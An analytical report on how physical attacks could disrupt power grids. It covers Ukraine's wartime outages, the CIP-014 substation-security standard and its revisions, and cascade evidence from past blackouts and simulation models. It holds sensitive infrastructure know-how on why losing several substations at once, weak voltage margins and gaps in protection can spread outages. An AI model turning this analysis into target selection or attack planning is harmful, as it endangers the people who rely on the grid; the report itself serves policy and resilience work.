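Ukraine's power system has been under attack for years, and the people who study the attacks tend to describe a continuing process rather than a single event. Olena Lapenko works on security and resilience at DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. She told Euromaidan Press, in *Lights on, economy limping* (2026), that the attacks come in waves of escalation, stabilisation and new strikes. In her view, Russia had not achieved its strategic goal but had created chronic instability. "This is a war of attrition," she said, and she expected recovery to take years.

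Repeated damage can cause a shortage that a single attack would not. Suppose a region has 40 large transformers and needs any 30 of them to meet winter demand. An attack that destroys six leaves 34, which is enough, and the region gradually replaces the six. Now suppose it instead loses two a month, and each replacement takes nine months to arrive. After nine months, the region is missing 18 transformers at any given time, and the remaining 22 cannot meet winter demand.

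The number of missing transformers levels off at the rate of loss multiplied by the replacement time. If replacements arrived in three months, the same two losses a month would leave only six transformers missing, as in the single attack. Halving the replacement time helps as much as halving the losses, but only if the region can work on every replacement at once. If it loses two transformers a month and has the crews and parts to replace only one, the backlog grows by one every month, and the region falls short in the eleventh month. Real transformers are not interchangeable, so a shortage would appear sooner in some places than in others.

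Conditions in Ukraine have at times resembled the worse case. Mukhina reported in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (November 2026) that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairs. In its review of wartime operations, DiXi Group attributed slow repairs to danger to crews, restricted access to sites, repeated air alerts, and too few materials and technical teams to serve several regions at once.

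DiXi Group shares one premise with the nine-substation claim, that a system built around large power stations and long transmission corridors has a few sites whose loss does disproportionate harm. It expects that loss to cause a regional shortage even when generators elsewhere have power to spare. Maxim Timchenko, who runs the Ukrainian energy company DTEK, made a related point in EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026), saying that attacks on lines and substations can interrupt service even while power stations are still generating.

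A shortage of this kind can hurt customers more than a collapse would, even if the grid never collapses. If a region can meet only four-fifths of its demand, operators can rotate outages so that each customer loses power for a fifth of the day, or 4.8 hours. For a million customers over 90 days, that comes to 432 million customer-hours, more than three times the total for a 12-hour blackout that hits 10 million. Researchers who looked only for cascades would count this as a success because the grid kept running throughout.

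Gradual damage also weakens the defences that the resilience view relies on. In a long campaign, a grid may spend months like the three-line city after its first loss, with every customer supplied but no margin for another failure. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy supply, wrote in October 2025 that Ukraine had made strong progress on repairs but that the risk of "widespread destabilisation" remained. The IEA's *Ukraine's energy system faces significant risks this winter as Russian threat evolves* (2026) repeated the warning a year later. Global Rift's *The War on the Grid* (2026) reports that Vitalii Zaichenko, head of Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, also said in October 2026 that the winter outlook had worsened. He advised households and businesses to get their own sources of power.

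### How far a war can teach about peacetime

The exhaustion view describes states at war, and it fits peacetime sabotage less well. Russia can fire missiles as well as drones, replace what it uses and attack again the next week. According to the IEA, it also has detailed knowledge of Ukraine's power system, which dates from the Soviet era. Saboteurs in a country at peace would have to keep attacking while the police looked for them, and repair crews could work without air alerts. Destroying two transformers a month for nine months is plausible for an army but much less so for a small group.

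The IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, published in February 2026, draws lessons from Ukraine's experience for energy systems worldwide. Its summary describes the measures Ukraine took as insights that "transcend the specific context of armed conflict". That claim is about defences, such as dispersed generators and faster repairs, which would help after an ice storm as well as after an air raid. It does not imply that a country at peace should expect a campaign like Russia's.

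Ukraine's record also gives some support to the view that grids resist collapse. The Razumkov Centre (2026), a think tank in Kyiv, concluded that Russia had tried and failed to cut off the whole Kyiv region in one of the coldest winters of the past decade. The national grid stayed synchronised with the rest of continental Europe. Repairs, foreign support and more imported power reduced the overall shortage threefold, and most regions were able to stop scheduled cuts to households. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, credited the outcome to Ukraine's efforts to defend, harden, decentralise and quickly restore its energy system, rather than to luck or mild weather. However, Ukraine had four years and a great deal of foreign help to prepare.

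Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Lessons from last winter* that Ukraine avoided a system collapse despite heavy attacks, but that the system remained highly vulnerable. They proposed ten measures, chosen mainly because Ukraine could carry them out in six to eight months, before the next winter. Their account supports both views, since Ukraine's grid has been hard to collapse but easy to keep short of power.

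Ukraine is not the only country to face such attacks. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, reports that in December 2026 Russia's energy minister called the country's grid stable while listing mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment in case power stations failed. His ministry acknowledged in a draft decree that damage from sabotage was directly affecting the output of electricity and heat. The Atlantic Council noted that Iranian drones have also hit oil and gas facilities in several Gulf states. These cases extend the exhaustion view to more countries, but a state was behind the attacks in each one. Outside war, the view depends on whether anyone other than a state could keep attacking for long enough.

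### Four questions that divide the views

The nine-substation claim, the resilience view and the exhaustion view disagree on four questions, which evidence can at least partly answer.

1. Do several simultaneous losses cascade? The nine-substation claim requires that they do, in all three interconnections on the same day. Under the resilience view, load shedding and distance usually stop the spread. The exhaustion view can be right in either case, but a grid that has already lost equipment has less margin against a cascade.

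2. What have attacks done so far? In peacetime the record consists of small attacks, and the dispute is over whether larger ones would have effects of the same kind. In war there have been many large attacks, and the dispute is over how much of the result depended on the attacker being a state.

3. How long does recovery take? The 18-month version of the nine-substation claim has most customers waiting for replacement equipment, while operators expect to reconnect them by other routes long before it arrives. Under the exhaustion view, the important comparison is between the time a repair takes and the time until the next attack.

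4. What does autonomy change? Drones and AI software agents that carry out tasks without a person steering them could let a small group strike many sites at once, which would make the nine-substation scenario easier to attempt. They could also let such a group continue for months, as only states have done until now. If they do neither, the resilience view keeps most of its force in peacetime.

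## What regulators found when they looked for critical substations

Since 2015, NERC's physical security standard, CIP-014, has required North American companies to look for substations whose loss would by itself cause cascading failures. In 2023 NERC reviewed what the companies had found and simulated the loss of thousands of substations that the standard does not cover. The results favour the view that the grid is resilient, but only for attacks on one site at a time.

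### How CIP-014 defines a critical substation

On 7 March 2014, a few days before the *Wall Street Journal* published its article on the nine substations, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. No reliability standard at the time specifically required companies to protect the grid against physical attack, according to FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the order that approved NERC's standard that November.

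The standard applies to companies that own high-voltage substations. An owner first picks out its larger and better-connected sites, using a filter that FERC had already accepted as technically sound. It then simulates the loss of each one to see whether this could cause instability (generators fall out of step or voltages keep sliding), uncontrolled separation (the grid breaks into unplanned islands) or cascading within an interconnection. A substation is critical if its loss could cause any of these. The owner must assess the threats to its critical substations and to the control centres that operate them, then write and carry out a security plan.

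An outside party checks the simulations, and another reviews the threat assessment and the plan. The owner chooses both and can reject their advice if it documents its reasons. FERC proposed letting government bodies add sites to an owner's list or remove them. It dropped the idea after receiving 33 sets of comments on its proposals, and said its enforcement powers, particularly targeted audits, would address its concerns. Owners must keep the lists confidential, so the public cannot check them.

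The standard does not count a substation as critical if losing it would black out a county but leave the rest of the grid running, as an attack did in Moore County, North Carolina, in 2022. NERC's first version might have excluded even more substations, because it used the phrase "widespread instability". FERC objected that "widespread" was undefined and that owners might use it to leave out important sites. NERC did not oppose a change but wanted the standard to stay focused on whole interconnections, not local effects. The purpose statement of the version now in force, as quoted in Troutman Energy Report (2026), no longer contains "widespread".

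### How many sites the owners found

On 15 December 2022, 12 days after the Moore County attack, FERC gave NERC 120 days to report on whether the standard covered the right substations, whether the required risk assessment was adequate, and whether every transmission substation and primary control centre should have a minimum level of protection. NERC filed its report on 14 April 2023.

About 10 per cent of transmission substations fell within the standard's scope, and when owners studied them, they found very few to be critical. This is evidence against the most alarming view of the grid, that losing a typical large substation could bring down an interconnection. If that were true, owners should have found many critical sites, because the standard's scope was already limited to the substations most likely to matter.

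However, the finding depends on studies that NERC found owners had carried out inconsistently. Some owners had not produced enough technical work to justify their choices, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC blamed the standard, which specified what owners had to look for but left them wide freedom in how to look.

Suppose, for example, that a simulation ends with 2,000 MW of customers cut off and the rest of the grid stable. One owner might count any uncontrolled loss above 1,000 MW as a cascade and list the substation as critical. Another might set the threshold at 3,000 MW and leave an identical substation off its list. Only the first owner would have to protect its substation, though neither would have made an engineering error.

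Owners also have a financial reason to prefer the looser reading, because they have to pay for a security plan for any substation deemed critical. This does not mean they cheated. The outside reviewer might have caught a weak study, and an owner would not want to be responsible for a regional collapse. But the count of critical substations would be more reliable if people with no stake in the answer made it using a single method.

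### What NERC's own simulations found

NERC also tested whether the filter missed any critical substations. It took substations outside the standard's scope, removed them from a computer model one at a time, and calculated whether the remaining network could carry the power. It ran 22,514 cases, of which 11,784 were unique. The software solved 17,070 of the 22,514 and failed to solve 445. The other 4,999 are not included in either count. NERC reported that no case showed instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading.

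Power-flow software starts from a guess about the voltage at every point in the network and adjusts it until the power flowing into each point equals the power flowing out. A case is unsolved if the software never reaches that balance. The network may have no workable state after the loss, which can be a sign of voltage collapse, or the software may have failed to find a workable state that exists, perhaps because the starting guess was poor or the model contained an error. An engineer has to examine a case to tell which has happened. The 445 unsolved cases make up about 2.5 per cent of the solved and unsolved cases together, so NERC's clean result depends partly on a judgement that they were not collapses.

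Even so, the exercise is fairly good evidence that an attacker could not bring down an interconnection by destroying just one of these smaller substations. It also supports NERC's conclusion, in answer to FERC's first question, that the standard's scope did not need to grow.

NERC's test was a preliminary screen that used steady-state calculations. Like any basic power-flow analysis, these leave out the seconds after a loss, when a grid may fail before reaching a state that would have been safe.

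Suppose that losing a substation cuts off an area with 1,000 MW of demand, where the generators are producing 800 MW and could produce 1,000 MW. A steady-state calculation can find a balance with every generator at full output, but until the generators reach that output, the area is 200 MW short. If their spinning parts hold four seconds' worth of energy at full output, the formula used earlier for the island gives a frequency that falls at 1.5 hertz per second. It would reach 59.3 hertz, where automatic load shedding generally began in the schemes of 2003, in about half a second. Customers could lose power, and the area might even go dark, although the steady-state result was correct. A dynamic simulation follows this period step by step, including the generators' swings and the action of automatic controls.

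NERC's most uniform test also left out the largest sites, because it covered only the substations that the filter had excluded, which were the least likely to cause a collapse. The evidence on the largest sites comes from the owners' inconsistent studies.

### From one site to several

Testing substations one at a time does not settle the nine-substation claim, which concerns losing several at once. Suppose that each line serving the city with three 100 MW lines comes through a different substation. All three substations would pass a test that removes one at a time, but losing any two at once would black out the city unless load shedding acted fast enough.

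A grid can pass every single-site test and still be seriously vulnerable to losing two sites at once. The N-1 criterion makes this pattern likely because it gives planners a reason to build enough spare capacity for one failure and less reason to pay for more. The 2013 FERC study looked for such combinations of losses, and NERC's results neither confirm nor contradict its findings.

Simulating combined losses also takes far more work than simulating single ones. A grid with 10,000 substations has 10,000 single losses to simulate, but about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Even a fast computer could not examine every large group in detail, so engineers have to decide which combinations to study. They may miss a dangerous combination, or make the grid look more fragile than it is if they study only the worst ones and describe the results as typical.

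The city's substations are close together and serve the same customers, so losing several of them is especially damaging. Losses far apart may hardly affect each other, because voltage and current disturbances weaken with distance. If one attack cuts off 50,000 customers in one state and a second cuts off 50,000 in another, the result may be 100,000 customers without power in an otherwise stable grid.

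Distance doesn't guarantee this, because both losses might push power onto the same long route between regions, or the first might use up spare generation that the grid needs for the second. Only simulations of several losses can show which outcome is more common, and NERC's 2023 exercise did not include any.

### The dispute over minimum protection

NERC's answer to FERC's third question caused more disagreement. NERC recommended against a common minimum level of protection for all transmission substations, calling such a rule "unlikely to be an effective approach", as Utility Dive reported. It argued that uniform measures would not address the particular threats each site faces. It preferred combining security at the sites with preparations for losing them, such as spare equipment and crews ready to respond.

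NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, also raised the issue of cost, saying that hardening substations could be extraordinarily expensive and that the spending should be in proportion to the risk it removed. He told FERC that companies had reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents to NERC's information-sharing centre in 2022, 10.5 per cent more than in 2021.

Critics thought the regulators were too timid. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2023) counted 1,072 electrical disturbances that companies had attributed to physical attack in reports to the Department of Energy between January 2010 and June 2023, or about 79 a year. The coalition called CIP-014 "obviously ineffective" and complained that FERC had refused for nine years to order a fundamental overhaul. It also said that FERC and NERC had excluded people who disagreed with the industry from their joint conference on physical security.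 A specialist from the security company Critical Insight told Utility Dive that the decision not to expand the standard was "curious".

The coalition's count shows that attacks are common, but it is a poor measure of whether CIP-014 works. The standard is meant to prevent a collapse of the interconnection, and the coalition itself said that a major blackout had not yet happened. The absence of a collapse does not prove that the standard is effective either, because there would also have been no collapse if none of those attackers had come near a critical site.

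NERC argued that a fixed baseline of protection would not hold up against a sophisticated or coordinated attack, according to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), an article by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on the standards. This is probably right, since a measure cheap enough to install at thousands of sites would do little to stop a capable group. But the argument leaves out less capable attackers, who can still black out a town. A modest measure might stop some of them.

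The decision to concentrate protection on a few critical sites also relies on tests that remove one site at a time. In a coordinated attack on several sites, the combination could matter more than any single site, and these tests might miss the most dangerous combinations. Spare equipment and quick repairs help whichever sites are hit, so the strength of NERC's position depends on how much of that preparation exists. CIP-014 sets no minimum for it. In 2014 FERC considered ordering NERC to report on such measures but decided not to at that time.

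### The revised standard

NERC did propose a change in response to FERC's second question, the quality of the risk assessment. A drafting team began work in November 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024, but it took until June 2026. Voting members gave the first draft 11.67 per cent approval, and successive drafts won 47, 57 and 79 per cent before the final ballot reached 80. Some members objected to the cost of more frequent studies and of paying outsiders to verify them, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the papers for the meeting that adopted the standard.

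FERC approved the new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026. FERC (2026) said in its summary of the order that the change would provide a consistent way to identify the substations and control centres critical to the bulk power system. Ampyx Cyber noted that nobody had protested. The standard takes effect on 1 October 2028, almost six years after the attack in Moore County.

The main change is that owners must write down their method, including their criteria for deciding when a simulated loss counts as instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading. They must also run dynamic simulations as well as steady-state ones, which skip the first few seconds after a loss. A late draft, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), also required both kinds of simulation at both high and low demand. That matters because voltage tends to sag when demand is high and can climb too far when it is low.

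The new version also requires owners to consider substations very close to the one under study, whoever owns them. The draft required an owner to simulate a fault at both sites. Including nearby substations is the first step away from strictly single-site tests, and it covers a single attack that reaches two neighbouring sites. Companies that own parts of the same substation must agree on who does the study.

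All owners will have to repeat the assessment at least once every 36 months. Until now, owners that had found a critical substation repeated it every 30 months, and those that had found none repeated it every 60. The second group will now reassess much more often, and its earlier conclusions are the most likely to go out of date as power stations close and demand grows.

Some of the old inconsistency may survive. The draft required each owner to state how much lost generation and demand it considered unacceptable, but did not set a common limit. Two owners could still reach different conclusions about identical substations, as in the example of the 1,000 MW and 3,000 MW limits, but a reviewer or auditor could now see why and ask each owner to defend its choice.

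Better simulations will also be only as accurate as their models. According to NERC's board papers, large computing loads such as data centres have repeatedly disconnected from the Eastern and Texas interconnections since 2022 in ways that planning studies had not predicted. A sudden loss of demand leaves generators producing too much power, so a model that omits this behaviour can wrongly predict what happens after an attack. Troutman Energy Report wrote that FERC ordered NERC in July 2026 to write standards addressing the problem.

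The security requirements in CIP-014 have hardly changed. An owner still weighs past attacks on similar sites and warnings from the police or intelligence agencies, then designs its own plan. The draft names no particular weapon, so a plan will cover drones only if the owner identifies them as a threat in its assessment. The draft calls for provisions to evaluate evolving threats, but an owner that relies mainly on the history of attacks near its own sites could be slow to prepare for a new method. According to FERC's summary, the revision clarifies which substations the standard covers, but the criteria are unchanged, and substations that don't meet them still have no minimum level of protection.

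| Test | Substations covered | Losses simulated together | Type of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' studies under the old standard | Those within the scope of CIP-014 | One | Largely the owner's choice |
| NERC's 2023 simulations | Those outside the scope | One | Steady-state |
| Owners' studies under CIP-014-4 | Those within the scope | One, plus any close neighbour | Steady-state and dynamic |
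| FERC staff's 2013 study | A selected list of 30 | Several, including distant ones | Power flow, with other methods possible |

When NERC described the final requirements to its board, it did not mention simulating the simultaneous loss of distant substations, and the 2025 draft did not require this. This follows from FERC's March 2014 definition of a critical facility as a single site whose loss could destabilise an interconnection. The later project aimed to make the assessment of such sites consistent, not to widen it.

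A wider test is difficult because each company studies its own substations. A coordinated attack could hit several companies' networks in different regions, and no single owner is responsible for the combined effect.

An interconnection-wide study would probably have to come from FERC, NERC or the regional bodies that oversee many owners. Whoever conducts it could not safely publish a list of the worst combinations, but could publish how many combinations were tried, what was assumed about demand and load shedding, and how many cases ended in collapse. NERC set a precedent in its 2023 exercise by reporting totals for thousands of simulated losses without identifying the substations.

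## What past blackouts and computer models show about cascades

NERC's 2023 simulations removed one substation at a time, so the best public evidence about several losses at once comes from accidents. Worldwide, one or two major power failures a year affect a large region or a whole country, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Official investigators reconstruct what happened, often second by second. Their reports cover small triggers that blacked out large areas and larger ones that did not.

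### Ohio and the north-east, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, demand around Cleveland and Akron was high but not a record. Several generators nearby were out of service, and another shut down at 13:31, leaving the area short of reactive power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled the grid's condition at 15:05 and found that it could still have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies.

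But at 14:14 the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the utility that served northern Ohio, and its operators did not notice. The regional coordinator, which should have caught problems that FirstEnergy missed, had lacked a working model of the grid since about 12:15.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three 345,000-volt lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not kept cut back. All three tripped, although each was carrying less than its rated limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the 138,000-volt lines in the area, which began to fail at 15:39. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron at this stage could have stopped the failures. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually affected. Nobody cut it because FirstEnergy's operators did not understand how serious the situation was.

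At 16:05:57 a fourth 345,000-volt line tripped with no fault on it, because its relay treated the strain on the grid as a short circuit. Lines across Ohio and Michigan began tripping at about 16:09. Power that could no longer reach Cleveland and Detroit directly surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, tripping lines and generators. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, and over the next minute or so it broke into islands.

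Some of the islands survived. Most of New England stayed on, together with Canada's Maritime provinces, because supply and demand there were close to balance. Part of western New York, which had large hydroelectric stations, also stayed on. To the south and west, the opened lines stopped the disturbance from spreading further.

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, poor tree trimming and poor support from the coordinators who were meant to watch the wider region. Operators did little in the hour between the loss of the first line and the start of the fast cascade. Because they never made the grid secure again between losses, losing three lines over 36 minutes did much the same harm as losing all three at once. A coordinated attack might not leave operators an hour to respond.

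### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The 2025 collapse began with voltage that was too high. On 28 April, a mild and sunny day, Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Local solar panels were meeting much of the nearby demand, so high-voltage lines were lightly loaded, which tends to raise their voltage. The voltage had been more erratic than usual since about 9 a.m. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that shortly after 10:30 it approached 435,000 volts in part of Spain's 400,000-volt network.

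Most of Europe keeps its 400,000-volt lines between 380,000 and 420,000 volts, but Spain's rules allowed brief rises to 435,000. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age, which left almost no margin between the voltage the rules allowed and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. These figures come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report by the expert panel that ENTSO-E convened.

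In the half hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth across the grid at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings with the agreed measures, which included cutting exports and switching lines back into service, but these also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) adds that the swings had earlier pulled the voltage down, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators switched the reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

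From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points on the network. Some large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in total, which pushed the voltage up further. Spain's rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the active power they produced, so they absorbed less as their output fell. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 units when it drops to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high and the grid needs it to absorb more.

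At 12:32:57 protection disconnected a transformer in southern Spain, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 MW, and within two more seconds another 928 MW. Including small plants, it lost more than 2,500 MW in 78 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused more plants to disconnect. Some plants' protection was set to act at lower voltages than the rules required, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

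By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, protection systems opened the alternating-current lines to France, and at 12:33:24 the last link, a direct-current one, also disconnected. A small area of France near the border briefly lost power. There was no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's summary of the investigation, *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The border stopped the collapse from spreading north, but it also limited how much help the peninsula could get from the rest of Europe.

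The plants that disconnected had been producing less than 3,000 MW, the sudden loss that European rules require the continent's fast reserves to cover, so the amount of lost generation does not explain the collapse. The experts found in simulations that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Even much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of the grid.

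Responsibility for the blackout is still in dispute. The head of the Spanish utilities' association blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for running with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning machines in step with the grid), according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled than on any other day in 2025 and counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the utilities in the dispute, paid for that review. The European experts, however, found that several conventional power stations had not delivered the voltage support that the rules expected of them. UKERC noted that the operator had already asked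 to change the rule on renewable plants and was waiting for approval.

The technical reviews of Spain's 2025 blackout agree that the country's voltage control was weak before the first plant disconnected. The Spanish government's inquiry had ruled out a cyberattack, as Enlit World reported. In November 2026 the oil company Repsol was suing Red Eléctrica and the distribution arms of three utilities for €120 million over damage at five industrial sites, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026). That dispute matters less for understanding cascades than the weak voltage control.

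### Two faults in the Balkans, June 2024

A smaller blackout a year earlier more closely resembles the case of several separate losses. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe* describes a day when temperatures passed 40 degrees in many places and air conditioning made up 30 to 35 per cent of electricity consumption. The region was importing heavily, and several lines were out of service for planned work.

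At 12:09 on 21 June a 400,000-volt line in Montenegro short-circuited through vegetation. Twelve minutes later the same thing happened to a line between Albania and Greece. Three more alternating-current lines and an undersea cable disconnected immediately afterwards, and the voltage collapsed. A large part of the grid in Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Croatia lost power, but the rest of continental Europe was not significantly affected, according to ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators.

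Here faults in two countries blacked out all or part of four countries. The two lines that failed both helped supply the same importing area, so the distance between them gave little protection. Operators had enough time to act in the twelve minutes between the faults, but they did not know they needed to because their systems did not show that the next loss would overload other lines.

### Losses that stayed contained

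Simultaneous losses do not always cascade. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost output from an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators almost simultaneously. The combined loss exceeded the operator's reserve. Automatic load shedding cut off about 5 per cent of demand, and the frequency recovered. More than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, but the rest of the country kept its supply.

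On 24 July 2021, nearly four years before the 2025 blackout, the Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid, according to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. A fire in southern France had disabled high-voltage lines, and the remaining links then tripped. Spain was importing power at the time, so the separation left the peninsula short of power and the frequency fell. Load shedding cut off enough customers to restore the balance, the peninsula kept running as an island, and operators reconnected it in about half an hour.

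In 2025 load shedding could not help, because the plants were disconnecting over high voltage. According to ACER, the 2021 inquiry had already asked regulators, grid operators and the owners of small generators to make sure that those generators met mandatory security requirements. Small solar installations disconnected again in 2025 when the voltage rose, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

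| Event | First losses | Condition of the grid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada, 2003 | Three high-voltage lines in 36 minutes | Short of reactive power, with operators' alarms not working | Blackout over an area of about 50 million people |
| Britain, 2019 | Several generators almost at once | Too little reserve, but effective load shedding | Over a million customers cut off for nearly an hour |
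| Iberia, 2021 | Lines in southern France | Importing power, with effective load shedding | Peninsula islanded, with some customers cut off briefly |
| Balkans, 2024 | Two lines in 12 minutes | Extreme heat, high imports and little voltage support | Blackout in all or part of four countries |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | One transformer and 355 MW of generation | High voltage with almost no margin, and slow manual controls | Blackout of both mainlands |

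The size of the first loss does not reliably predict the size of the blackout. The 2025 collapse had the smallest trigger of those measured in megawatts, while Britain lost several times as much generation without a collapse. In both large blackouts, the grid looked secure on paper but had already lost much of its margin. The response was either missing or suited to a different problem. In the contained cases, automatic protection addressed the actual problem within seconds.

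This supports the nine-substation claim in one way, because it shows that a large area can lose power without the grid first losing much equipment. But every one of these cascades stopped inside its interconnection, even in 2003, when the operators did little to resist it. None came close to blacking out a whole interconnection on the scale of the eastern United States, let alone three on the same day. They also left most of the equipment intact, whereas after an attack that wrecked substations, the grid would have to restart without them.

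The cases also can't show how often several losses lead to collapse, because investigators write long reports about blackouts and few about days when the grid withstood such losses. Computer models can in principle estimate this by simulating thousands of cases, but their results depend heavily on what they include.

### Why models disagree

The simplest models treat a grid as a network of dots (substations and power stations) joined by links (the lines between them). They ignore the physics of electricity, so they need little computing power or data, as *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) explains. They became popular in the 2000s, when physicists were studying many kinds of network this way. Some of the results reached the press, as in a March 2010 *New York Times* article headlined "Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S."

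In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared network models with a model that calculated power flows. They had noticed that two network studies had reached opposite conclusions from similar data on the North American grid.

A very small grid shows the difference. Suppose power travels from a generator to a city by two routes, one through substations A, B and C and the other through D and E. If B fails, many network models reassign its load to its neighbours, A and C. In a real grid, no power can pass through B, so all of it shifts to D and E, and C may carry nothing. These models therefore add load to the wrong substations, and the error affects every later step of the cascade they simulate.

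One of the network measures that the three researchers tested was connectivity loss:

*C* = 1 − average of (*nᵢ* ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of generators in the network, and *nᵢ* is the number that point *i* can still reach through working lines. If a network has ten generators and the average point can still reach nine, *C* is 0.1. *C* does not reflect whether the lines can carry the power. All nine might be reachable only through one line that is about to overload.

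Their power-flow model set the flow on each line equal to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends, divided by the line's reactance (its main form of impedance). After a component failed, the model recalculated all the flows, disconnected the next line that stayed badly overloaded, and repeated this until nothing more was overloaded. If the grid split, generators on each island could adjust their output by up to 10 per cent. If that was not enough, the model shut down generators where there was too much supply and cut off customers where there was too little. The size of the blackout was the total demand cut.

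Hines and colleagues ran both kinds of model on a standard test network and on 40 areas of the Eastern Interconnection, which together held 29,261 of the 49,907 points in NERC's planning data. The measures showed similar trends when averaged over many runs but agreed poorly on individual runs. Across all simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23 per cent of the variation in blackout size. When the researchers removed points at random, the correlation was 0.21 and the share was about 4 per cent. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than a tenth still produced very large blackouts.

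They concluded that network measures alone can be misleading and might lead people to spend money in the wrong places. That is a good reason to distrust any claim about national collapse that rests only on a map of connections. But network models do not always exaggerate, since connectivity loss roughly predicted the smallest blackout that might follow, and many blackouts were much larger.

In the study's power-flow model, removing ten points at random cut off about 20 per cent of demand on average. However, the researchers simulated each area separately, so an area could not draw power from its neighbours or spread a cascade to them. A substation may also contain several of the model's points. For these reasons, the figure can't be scaled up to an interconnection.

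### How far to trust the models

Hines and colleagues used a power-flow model based on the "DC approximation", which is common because it is fast. It treats voltage as constant everywhere and leaves out reactive power. The 2024 and 2025 blackouts were both voltage failures, the first from low voltage and the second from high voltage, so this kind of model could not have reproduced how either happened. It can simulate overloads spreading from line to line, as in the early part of the 2003 blackout, but not the false relay readings that low voltage caused.

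Full alternating-current models, which include voltage and reactive power, are the most accurate, according to *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, but they often need too much computing to be practical for large systems and many failures. Faster computers have eased that limit since 2013, and NERC's 22,514 steady-state cases show that large batches are now feasible, at least for single losses.

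A model with accurate equations can still miss a cascade if its data are wrong. Before the Balkan blackout, grid operators and regional centres had checked the area and rated it N-1 secure. ENTSO-E later reported that nobody had detected the overloads that would follow the loss of the first line, or recognised that the area's voltage might become unstable. Operators' real-time systems did not cover enough of their neighbours' grids. One set of forecasts listed a line as disconnected, while another listed it as connected.

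Models can also be wrong about plants' protection settings, which largely determine how far a simulated cascade goes. In the Spanish blackout, many plants' settings differed from the requirements, and a model that assumed compliance would have kept those plants running. Rooftop solar panels are even harder to model, because each is too small for grid operators to monitor but together they can change the result. EPRI warned that rapid switching by operators can also outpace the software that checks whether the grid is still secure.

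Models work better in hindsight, because modellers can correct their data until the simulation matches what happened. With measurements from the day, the European experts could test what would have happened with more inertia or more reactive power, and the results are among the investigation's most useful findings. A forecast of an attack can't be checked this way. Leaving out voltage or faulty protection makes a grid look sturdier than it is, and leaving out load shedding or help from neighbouring grids makes it look weaker.

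### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a study that simulated the loss of several substations at once across a whole interconnection and followed the effects over the first seconds and minutes. It would need alternating-current and dynamic simulations, load shedding, and the protection settings engineers actually find at power stations. It should test ordinary combinations of substations as well as the kind of collapse scenarios FERC's staff looked for in 2013. The published results could give the share of cases that collapsed at each level of demand without naming any site.

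To be convincing, such a model would also have to reproduce the peninsula's survival in 2021 and its collapse in 2025, starting from measured conditions and without adjustments made after the modellers had seen the outcome. The experts recommended that European operators save a common model of the grid immediately after every major event, which would make such tests much easier. Investigators now have to assemble the data from many companies, sometimes after legal negotiations.

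Records of near misses would help too. If three or more major components went out of service within ten minutes 100 times a year worldwide, one or two large blackouts a year would mean that 1 or 2 per cent of such events end in collapse. If it happened 10,000 times a year, the share would be a hundred times smaller. Utilities and regulators hold much of the information needed to count these events. The count would show how much margin grids usually have, though it would not give the odds for a deliberate attack.

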